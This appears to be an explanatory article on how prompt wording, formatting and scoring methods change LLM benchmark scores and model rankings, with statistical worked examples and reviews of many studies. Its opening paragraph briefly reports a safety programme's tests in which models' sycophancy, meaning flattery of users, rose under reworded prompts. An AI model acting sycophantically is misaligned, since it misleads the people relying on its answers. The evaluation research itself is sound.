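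In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme made this comparison with tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They gave 14 models 26 variations of a few base prompts, running each variation four times and each original 20 times. They compared the size of the change after rewording with that between repeats, ignoring direction so that a rise under one variation could not cancel a fall under another. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models changed more after rewording than between repeats. Most also did in the other two tests, but less clearly.

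The evidence is thin, because the three tests used only seven base prompts in total. The honesty and persuasion tests also had yes-or-no outcomes, and the average of four such runs can have a standard error as large as 25 percentage points. Some variations changed more than the wording. For example, presenting a request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy, but this arguably changes the request itself.

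*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, also combines repeats and variations. It tested 18 models on 544 elementary text and image prompts, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. On average, they succeeded every time in 85.8% of families. The best result was 92.4%, from GPT-6.2 Astra according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

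Much of that fall may be arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt will get four in a row right with probability 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89, even if wording makes no difference. The prompts in a family can also differ in their objects or layout, as Faisal notes, so a failure may come from a harder item, a different wording or chance. Kelly and colleagues define one measure for repeated runs of a single prompt and another for whole families, and comparing the two would help show how much failure the variations add. The failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts.

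### Estimating all the parts together

When the table of marks has several items, instructions and repeats, an evaluator can estimate every variance at once with a *mixed model*, the standard tool of generalizability theory. A mixed model is a regression that treats the items, the instructions and their combinations as random draws from larger pools.

Kishore demonstrates the method on simulated data, in which three language models rate learners' responses under four prompts, with five runs of each combination. The usual check is whether repeated runs agree, and here they do, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement) for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. But real differences between the learners' responses account for only 67.5% of the variance in ratings. Another 9.5% comes from models ranking the responses differently, 4.8% from some models being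 stricter overall and 3.3% from some prompts being stricter. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't measure these differences between models and prompts, because each run uses the same model and prompt.

The tutorial also shows that four prompts are too few to estimate the variance due to prompts precisely. The estimate is 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996, so the choice of prompt might hardly matter or might matter nearly as much as the response itself, whose variance is 1.089. Missing replies are a smaller problem, since deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no estimate by more than 0.001.

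In another simulation, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) models a judge that always gives the same score when the phrasing of its instruction stays the same. Repeating the prompt would show no variation, but an analysis with three phrasings finds a phrasing variance of 0.177, compared with about 1.0 for real differences between the items being judged. Both simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence of how sensitive real models are to phrasing.

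One of those assumptions is that the instructions are interchangeable samples of the same request. Messing requires them to have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. By this standard, many published sets of "prompt variants", including the five that Karmakar and Chatterjee used, mix wording with other changes. Messing also distinguishes causes of variation that an evaluator can average out from deliberate choices such as the model, temperature and scoring method. Running more prompts doesn't correct for an unusual scoring method, so the evaluator has to try other methods or report how much the result depends on the one used.

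The choice of judge model can affect scores more than the prompt does. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in judges' scores to the judge model, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between them. The interaction is larger than the strategy's overall effect because a strategy that raises one judge's scores may lower another's. On summarisation, the choice of judge explains 43.8% of the variance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same material, and differences in the material accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Both studies concern open-ended ratings, so their figures may not apply to multiple-choice scoring.

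### How Brittlebench divides the variance

Romanou and colleagues apply a two-part version of this analysis to models that take benchmarks. Their table for each model and benchmark has one row per item and one column per version of the prompt, and each cell is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer. They divide the variance of all the cells into

total variance = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance across items of each item's average mark. V_prompt is the variance of one item's marks across the versions, averaged over items. The *brittleness ratio* is the sum of V_prompt over all the benchmarks, divided by the sum of V_item + V_prompt over all the benchmarks.

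The ratio is easier to interpret as a rate of changed marks. If a model's average accuracy is 65%, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23. With a ratio of one half, V_prompt is about 0.11. PromptSensiScore, the chance that two versions of a question get different marks, is roughly twice V_prompt, or 23%.

The main tests applied 15 kinds of edit, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, and covered eight models. Nearly all the edits changed the questions and not the instruction about how to give the answer, so the results mostly concern question rewording and spelling. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 examples of the edits most likely to damage a question and found lost information in only five.

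The table shows how many points a model lost under the worst edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
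| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model's accuracy except GPT-5's, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's by two to three points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The losses in the first column come from severe damage to the text. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, and the spacing edit that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy most had a 10% chance of inserting up to ten spaces after any character. An ordinary user's typing errors would probably lower accuracy much less.

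The figures for GPT-5 need particular caution. It ran with minimal reasoning and averaged 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, so something about the setup probably lowered its scores. The 95% interval for its paraphrasing loss runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points, compared with 0.00 to 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5, and both intervals come from resampling just six benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these results are weak evidence about either company's current models.

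The scorer may also have contributed. In the main results, typos, deleted small words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6%. In the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, the same three edits lowered its accuracy without reasoning by 2.8 points, from 92.0%. That analysis excluded questions for which the scorer could not extract an answer. It may also have given large benchmarks more weight, so the exclusions may not explain the whole difference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

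Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Paraphrases mostly caused small changes, with average rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so these averages correspond to two or three such swaps. Line breaks around the prompt lowered the correlation to 0.63. Some of the swaps may be due to chance, because each version was run only once and Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B began less than two points apart.

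The edits reduced scores on writing code almost to zero. Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level edits. The models copied the stray spaces into their programs, which then failed to run. The edits arguably changed the task here, since names in code have to match exactly.

### What the brittleness ratio can hide

Edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The ratio can be high even when few answers change. Suppose two models are tested on 100 items, and each gets ten of them right in half of the versions and wrong in the other half. The first model always gets the other 90 right, while the second always gets 50 right and 40 wrong. V_prompt is 0.025 for both, but the ratio is 53% for the first and 10% for the second, because the first has no items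 that it always gets wrong and therefore has a much smaller V_item.

The ratio was above one half on MMLU and GPQA, which Romanou and colleagues suggest is because the models have nearly saturated these benchmarks. That could be right for MMLU, but guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for the weaker models on GPQA. If a model guesses independently on each of 16 versions of a question, about 94% of the variance (15/16) counts as V_prompt, even though the model has no ability that the wording could affect.

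V_prompt reflects the choice of edits as well as sampling noise. The researchers acknowledge that harsher edits would raise V_prompt for every model. Ratios from different benchmarks of this kind are therefore not comparable.

### Why V_prompt is not the spread across instructions

V_prompt and the spread across instructions can give opposite impressions of the same results. Here a model attempts four items under two instructions.

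| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Instruction B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The two instructions produce equal scores, so the spread is zero. But the model answers each item correctly under only one of them, so every item has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. V_item is therefore 0, V_prompt is 0.25, and the brittleness ratio is 100%.

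The general relation follows from splitting each mark's distance from its item's average. Let s(i) be the score under instruction i, s̄ the average score and ȳ(d) the average mark of item d. Then

y(d, i) − ȳ(d) = [s(i) − s̄] + [y(d, i) − ȳ(d) − s(i) + s̄].

The first bracket is the instruction's effect on the whole task. The second is whatever is specific to that item, and for each instruction it adds up to zero over the items. When both sides are squared and averaged, the cross-terms therefore vanish, leaving

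V_prompt = variance of scores across instructions + average squared item-specific change.

In this formula, the variance of scores is calculated with a divisor of k. This variance can never exceed V_prompt, and equals it only if each change of instruction moves every mark by the same amount. In the notation used earlier, V_prompt is about W + C + E with one run per prompt, while the variance of the task's scores is about W + (C + E)/n. Scattered flips therefore count in full towards V_prompt, but their contribution to the variance of scores is divided by n.

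The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much of V_prompt comes from changes in average accuracy. Of the models tested, Llama-3.1-8B varied most. Its average accuracy over the original questions and the 15 edits was 39%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points (a variance of 0.0043). The total variance of its marks is at most 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.24. If about half of that is V_prompt, changes in average accuracy make up only about 4% of V_prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the figure is about 1%. The share within a single benchmark is probably higher, because opposing shifts on different benchmarks partly cancel in the six-benchmark average, but most of V_prompt must still come from marks that change in both directions.

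Romanou and colleagues cannot report this division directly because their statistical model treats the edits as separate for each item and has no term for an edit's effect across all items. Every item received the same 15 kinds of edit, so they could have used a crossed model that includes this term. That model would have distinguished the quotation-mark edit, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average by 21.6 points, from edits that changed the scores on many individual items but not the average.

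### A standard deviation that mixes questions with phrasings

A single standard deviation can also reflect question difficulty rather than sensitivity to wording. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on situations where one person's data exposes other people, such as sharing a group photo. It asked nine questions about each of 97 scenarios and phrased each question in five ways. Each question works like a task, with the scenarios as its items and the phrasings as its instructions.

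The paper reports one standard deviation per model as evidence of prompt sensitivity, ranging from 0.106 to 0.218 with Qwen2.5-72B as judge. If each standard deviation was computed over all 45 combinations of question and phrasing, it also reflects differences in difficulty between the nine questions.

The standard deviation may come almost entirely from differences between questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's lowest accuracy, supposedly from its worst combination of question and phrasing, is 3.7%. That is also its average over all five phrasings of one question, which asks whether several people own the data. The lowest accuracy for a single phrasing could equal that average only if all five phrasings gave the same accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's lowest accuracy, 47.6%, likewise matches its average on another question. The simplest explanation is that Hussain and colleagues averaged over the phrasings first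 and then took the standard deviation across questions.

Their data does contain strong evidence of sensitivity in a different analysis. For the question about which other people the data concerns, they count how many scenarios each model got right under all five phrasings and how many it got right under at least one. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the counts for Qwen2.5-72B were 27 and 84, so the mark changed between phrasings in 57 of the 97 scenarios. Over all eight models, it changed in 417 of 776 combinations of model and scenario, or 54%. The models ran at temperature zero, which leaves little room for sampling noise, but inconsistent judging could explain part of the figure. The two judges disagreed on 6.5% of the answers to this question.

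## How far wording moves scores and rankings

Answers that flip between right and wrong when an instruction is reworded may cancel out in a model's average score, but people mostly run benchmarks to compare models. Suppose two models attempt a task under two wordings of the instruction.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Instruction 2 | 69% | 71% | 70% |

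Model A leads model B by four points under instruction 1. Under instruction 2, A scores three points lower and B three points higher, so their average is the same but A trails by two. If instruction 2 had instead lowered both scores by ten points, the scores would have changed more, but A would still lead by four. Changing the instruction reverses the order of two models only if its effects on their scores differ by more than the original gap between them.

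### Measuring ranking agreement

With more than two models, an evaluator needs a number that measures how similar the full rankings are across instructions. In this example, each of three instructions produces a ranking of three models, with 1 as the best.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Instruction 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Instruction 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
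| Sum of ranks | 4 | 6 | 8 |

*Kendall's W* measures how far apart the sums are. If m instructions rank n models, Rⱼ is the sum for model j and R̄ is the mean of the sums, then

W = 12 Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄)² ÷ (m²(n³ − n)).

Here the mean is 6, so W = 12 × (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ (9 × 24) ≈ 0.44. If all three instructions had produced the order A, B, C, the sums would have been 3, 6 and 9, and W would have been 1.

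*Kendall's τ* (tau) compares two rankings at a time. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order under both instructions, minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Between instructions 1 and 2, only A and B change places, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. Between instructions 2 and 3, B drops from first to last, which reverses two pairs, so τ ≈ −0.33. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, so a τ of 0.9 means 5% of pairs are reversed.

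W is also closely related to Spearman's correlation, which Hua and colleagues averaged over pairs of templates. Without ties,

average Spearman correlation = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1),

which is 0.17 in this example. Rankings in random order have an average correlation of about zero, so their W is about 1/m. That is 0.33 for three instructions but less than 0.01 for 200, so the same W represents weaker agreement when there are only a few instructions. All these measures ignore the size of the gaps. A swap between models 0.1 points apart counts as much as one between models 20 points apart.

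### Changes of format in 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, one of the best-known early studies, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of the prompt. They varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of the answer options. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, with models that included three sizes of LLaMA-2.

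The gap between the best and worst prompt format reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, the largest gap among hundreds of combinations of task, model and number of worked examples. The median gap was 7.5 points. If scores are normally distributed, a 7.5-point range across ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Format still affected scores in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included more worked examples.

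To test many more formats without a full run for each, Sclar and colleagues tried formats on small batches of items and gave more batches to those that looked likely to be the best. They searched for the worst format in the same way. This let them cover 320 formats with GPT-3.5-Turbo for under $10 per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

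They also found that when either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so chance in the choice of items probably doesn't explain most of them.

The scoring method may explain some of these gaps, however. The main results compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, and the same method produced very large swings in Gemma-2's scores in the tests by Hua and colleagues. A stricter method, which checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, gave even larger gaps.

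Some later models have the same weakness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) examined delimiters, the characters that separate parts of a prompt, in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Telling the model which delimiter the prompt used raised average performance by 1.5% to 27.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. Fine-tuning with randomly varied delimiters did not make the models less sensitive.

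### Thousands of instructions in 2024

Mizrahi and colleagues studied the wording of instructions rather than their format. Their study covers 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction and item. The main comparison used 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and a separate, smaller test used four OpenAI models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote new instructions in three ways. The first was to rephrase an existing instruction, and the second was to describe the task and then write instructions from that description. The third method split the second into three requests and added example inputs and outputs. After people checked the instructions, about 219 per task remained for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 147 for BIG-bench Hard. The paper's text gives 240 and 175, which match the counts before checking. For BIG-bench Lite, the researchers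 used instructions that people had written for Sun and colleagues' study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Instructions per task | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | about 219 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | about 147 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7–12 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The missing-letter task had the lowest W, 0.27. With that many instructions, the average Spearman correlation between rankings is also about 0.27, so the ranking under one instruction poorly predicted the ranking under another. On the task with the highest W, a set of logical deduction problems, nearly any instruction would have produced a similar ranking.

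Mizrahi and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the instructions within each model, to check whether some are consistently better than others. They found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks in LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. On BIG-bench Lite, where the test had less power to detect a difference because there were far fewer instructions per task, seven of the 14 results had p-values below 0.05.

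The test detects score differences between instructions, which the caption to their results table wrongly describes as differences between model rankings. An instruction that lowered every model's score by ten points would produce a significant result without changing the order of any two models. Among the individual tasks, one about sports had strong ranking agreement (W = 0.87) despite a highly significant difference between instructions, while a recommendation task had weaker agreement (W = 0.63) but no significant difference (p = 0.90).

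The paper's most dramatic reversals should be discounted. T0pp came first on one BIG-bench Hard task under one instruction and ninth under another, and 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions with a negative τ. But Mizrahi and colleagues looked for the pair of instructions with the lowest τ on each task, and 147 instructions form more than 10,000 pairs. They also used only 100 items per instruction, so some models probably changed places by chance.

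Scoring probably contributed too. The BIG-bench tasks used exact matching, which gives no credit for a correct answer inside a full sentence. LMENTRY has its own scoring program, but some of its results are also too low to reflect ability alone. In one task, the model must choose which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing should score about 50%. Vicuna-13B scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 15% over all of them. In many replies, it must have either failed to choose one of the two words or answered in a form that the program did not recognise.

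Ambiguous instructions can lower a model's score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% when the instruction asked which word is a rhyme for "X", "Y" or "Z", and 85% when a colon replaced the first comma. The version with the comma can be read as a request for a new word that rhymes with any of the three, while the colon makes it clear that the choice is between "Y" and "Z". The wording did affect the score, but this is weak evidence that the model recognised rhymes poorly or inconsistently.

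BIG-bench Hard may have had higher agreement than LMENTRY partly because its prompts made the expected answer format clearer. The models did so badly on it at first that Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the expected output to every instruction and tested only the 11 largest models. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the example.

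### Separating the parts of a prompt

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, combined changes that earlier studies had made separately. They varied five features of multiple-choice prompts: 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six orders of the options, and either no worked examples or five. Every combination together gives

13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 prompts per question.

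They applied these to 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected more than 250 million answers from Llama, OLMoE and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each reply by matching it to the answer option closest in meaning.

Habba and colleagues crossed the features, so they could estimate the effect of phrasing alone. For each phrasing, they averaged accuracy over all 504 combinations of the other features. Mistral's averages differed by eight points. Every phrasing was tested with the same questions and the same mix of formats, so this is better evidence that instruction wording affects scores than a comparison of two whole prompts would be. Across the five features, they report differences of more than ten points and changes in model rankings, but no overall figure for ranking agreement.

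The study's most striking result is that OLMoE's scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99%. This range is much weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because it probably comes largely from a preference for certain answer positions. One of the option orders puts the correct answer first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% under that order and zero under an order that always put the correct answer somewhere else.

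Worked examples reduced the variation in all the models, though accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on several datasets. The best format also differed between models. OLMoE scored highest when Greek letters labelled the options, while Mistral scored higher with two other kinds of label. Using Greek letters for every model would therefore have favoured OLMoE.

### Falling scores and steadier rankings

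Two later studies reworded the questions and found much more stable rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on 52,935 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, while the instruction stayed the same.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of original and paraphrased ones, and only one scored lower. The average score over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the first paraphrase, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. Across the six wordings, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions. But on each benchmark, τ between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9, so the paraphrases reversed fewer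 than about 28 of the 561 pairs of models.

Some of the fall may come from faults in the paraphrases, which the researchers had not yet checked by hand. They prompted GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments "in a natural way". HellaSwag consists of unfinished passages for which the tested model must choose an ending, so a paraphrase that supplied its own ending would have spoiled the question.

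Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes of vocabulary separately from changes of grammar. To change the vocabulary, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. To change the grammar, a program identified the parts of each sentence and Llama-3.3-70B rearranged them, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The researchers gave the original and altered versions to 23 models, from Gemma-3-270M to Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and without worked examples.

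The benchmarks were MMLU, AMEGA, and 1,000 questions from the reading test SQuAD. SQuAD scores here measure word overlap with the reference answer. AMEGA uses a language model to mark free-form medical answers against clinical guidelines, and its scores are out of 50.

| Benchmark | Average fall, synonyms | Average fall, grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
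| SQuAD | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, substituting synonyms lowered the average model's score by almost eight points but reversed the order of only two or three of the 253 pairs of models. The lowest τ, 0.87, corresponds to about 16 reversed pairs. These correlations are fairly high, although Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings are brittle on complex tasks. The benchmarks with less stable rankings also differ from MMLU in ways other than complexity. MMLU has nearly 16,000 questions in this study, and the models' scores range from 13% to 86%. On SQuAD, the models in eighth to thirteenth place are within 1.2 points of each other, so a small change in scores can reorder them.

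The 7.72-point drop on MMLU probably overstates the effect of harmless synonyms. In the paper's example question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The first is the established name of Maslow's theory, and a student who learned that name might hesitate over the second. The grammatical changes did not alter this question's options, which may explain part of the difference between the two drops.

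Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), and they take this as a sign that larger models can be less robust. A simpler explanation is that weak models had fewer points above chance to lose. Guessing scores 25%, so GPT-OSS-120b, at 86.1%, was 61.1 points above chance and lost 9.7 of them, or 16%. Gemma-3-1B was only 13.8 points above chance and lost 2.7, a slightly larger share at 20%.

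Scores can also change while rankings stay stable when researchers replace the whole test set. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that image-recognition models kept much the same order from one dataset to another even though their accuracies did not carry over. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

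Hardt does not think the same stability extends to language models tested on many tasks. Some models were trained on more material like the test, so a worse model may rank higher because it is better prepared. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the best ones. To correct for unequal preparation, he proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

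*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but much more alike after every model had the same kind of preparation. Familiar instructions may distort rankings in a similar way. If one developer trained its model on a benchmark's usual wording and another did not, the ranking partly reflects that difference in training.

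### Why the studies disagree about rankings

Much of the disagreement follows from the size of the gaps between models. Suppose two models' average scores over all reasonable instructions differ by g, and each model's score varies across instructions with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a bell curve and is independent in the two models, the probability that a random instruction puts the weaker model ahead is

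Φ(−g ÷ (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Gap between the models | Reversal if σ is 3 points | Reversal if σ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 48% |
| 5 points | 12% | 41% |
| 20 points | below 0.1% | 17% |

The models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* had average scores from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far apart. Because Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, it can be high even if the top five models, which a buyer is likely to compare, often change order.

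Changes that affect all models alike also preserve the ranking. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across instructions, the standard deviation of the gap between them falls from σ√2 to σ√0.4. For a five-point gap and a σ of three points, the chance of a reversal drops from 12% to about 0.4%. The synonyms on MMLU probably had a similar effect across models, because they lowered most of the stronger models' scores by eight to ten points.

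How far scores move also depends on whether researchers reword the questions or the instruction. When they paraphrase each question separately, the effects mostly cancel in a model's average, but a new instruction can help or hurt a model on every item. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reduced the effects of single paraphrases further by drawing a random wording for each question 1,000 times and ranking the models by their median score.

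A fixed instruction can make a wrong ranking look reliable. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, as if all their replies had been counted as the same option. One was Gemma-7B, whose updated version averaged 59%. The most likely explanation is that Gemma-7B could not give its answer in the required form, a single digit. Paraphrasing the questions would not fix that, so the model stayed near the bottom under every paraphrase. A different instruction might have moved it up many places. The researchers say they saw no change in answers when they modified the instruction, but they did not test this systematically.

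The scorer has the clearest effect, because Hua and colleagues raised ranking agreement on several benchmarks just by switching to an LLM judge. Mizrahi and colleagues would probably have found higher agreement with a scorer that accepted correct answers in any form. It isn't possible to tell from their data how much higher, since the tasks with strict matching were not the ones with the lowest agreement.

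The effect of the models' age is harder to assess. Mizrahi and colleagues mostly tested small models from 2022 and 2023, while Kostić and colleagues included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may well follow unusual instructions more reliably, but the two studies also differ in what they reworded, how they scored responses and how many items they used.

Similar results can also seem contradictory when they are reported with different statistics. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure is compatible with an average τ above 0.9. One swap between neighbours among six models leaves a τ of 0.87, so if 63% of edits caused one such swap and the rest caused none, the average τ would be 0.92. Some of their edits caused more reshuffling than that, but the 63% figure alone doesn't show it.

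### Evidence from models released in 2026

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Humanity's First Exam did include GPT-6.2 Astra, but its variations change the items as well as the wording.

Other faults in a benchmark can change a recent model's score by more than any of the average falls above. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts review questions, reference answers and replies from six physics benchmarks. Grading errors, incorrect reference answers or unclear questions explained most of the reviewed replies that had been marked wrong. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The experts also corrected answers and removed some questions, so these gains do not measure sensitivity to wording,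 but they do suggest caution about attributing a low score to the model itself.

Comparisons are harder still for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. According to Epoch AI, results on agent benchmarks, especially those of weaker models, depend heavily on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish coding results with very little information about prompts, tools or scoring. In September 2026, the published figures had Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie considers this order too simple. Without the prompts and scaffolds, outsiders can't rerun the tests under other instructions to check whether it holds.

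## Choosing the instructions and how many to use

The instructions an evaluator chooses to test partly determine how much a model's benchmark scores vary. On multiple-choice questions, Pecher and colleagues found about ten times as much variation across minimal prompts as across clear ones. Both results are correct, but each describes a model together with a set of instructions. A variance therefore means little unless the evaluator says which wordings it is meant to cover, such as those a careful developer would write or those members of the public would type.

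### Where the wordings come from

| Source | How to check equivalence | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| People write instructions from a description of the task | Other people read them | Few writers, often with similar backgrounds |
| A language model paraphrases an original | People compare each version with the original | Unusually clear wording, or too close to the original |
| A program or model makes controlled changes of synonym or syntax | Rules limit the change, but someone still has to read the result | A narrow range, with some phrases nobody would use |
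| Users' own prompts | People confirm that each one asks for the same task | Wording mixed up with what the user is asking about |

Having people write the instructions is slow, and the writers may not resemble the people who will use the model. The 36 graduate students who wrote instructions for Sun and colleagues probably phrase requests differently from most customers who use a shop's chatbot.

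Language models can easily write thousands of paraphrases, but these may be unusually clear. Romanou and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4o's reworded questions. A paraphraser that clarifies an ambiguous request removes some of the variation the evaluator wants to measure. Paraphrases can also be too similar. To test an LLM judge, Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 10,000 variations of a prompt, then deleted those that were too much alike until 100 remained. Those 100 are no longer a random sample of what ChatGPT writes. Rare phrasings count as much as common ones, which probably raises the score variance.

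Controlled changes are best for finding causes, because if two instructions differ only in one verb, the verb explains any reliable difference in score. But the resulting spread in scores covers only that kind of edit. Automatic synonym substitution can also replace established terms, as it did in the study by Kostić and colleagues.

Users' wording is the closest match to how people will use a model, but it is the hardest to turn into a fair test. Users often mix the instruction with their particular question, and those with harder questions may also phrase their requests differently. The evaluator therefore has to separate each instruction from its question and apply every instruction to the same set of items. Records of real use also show how common each kind of wording is, so the evaluator can give common wordings more weight.

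How to interpret a percentile of scores also depends on where the wordings came from. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 5th percentile as the performance that a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95th as an expert's. This interpretation holds only if the wordings tested include the kinds that such users and experts would write. Maia Polo and colleagues made their 100 MMLU templates by varying the format with Sclar and colleagues' method, so the 5th percentile there reflects unlucky formatting more than a novice's instructions.

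### Checking that the task stays the same

A practical test of whether two instructions are equivalent is whether the same replies are correct under both. Changing "word" to "term" in the missing-letter task fails this test, because "road map" becomes a correct answer. Automatic similarity measures help find near-duplicates but can't replace this test. For example, "Write a word that contains the letter e" differs by only one word from "Write a word that omits the letter e" but asks for the opposite.

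Faulty instructions can dominate the variance even when they are rare. Suppose that 10% of the instructions are faulty, the share that Mizrahi and colleagues' checkers rejected on one benchmark. If these lower the score by 30 points, and scores within the good and faulty groups both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance in squared points is

5² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 30² = 25 + 81 = 106,

which gives a standard deviation of 10.3 points, twice the true figure. The checkers should make their decisions before they see any scores. Otherwise they will be tempted to look for faults only in the instructions that did badly, and the model will seem steadier than it is.

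### How many instructions for an average

If scores under different instructions have a standard deviation of σ, the average over k randomly drawn instructions has a standard error of σ ÷ √k, by the same arithmetic that lowered the variance in CIF-Bench. With a σ of 5 points and 25 instructions,

5 ÷ √25 = 1 point.

A 95% interval is then about two points either way. To narrow that to one point, the evaluator would need (1.96 × 5)² ≈ 96 instructions. These figures leave out the error from the choice of items, which adding instructions doesn't reduce.

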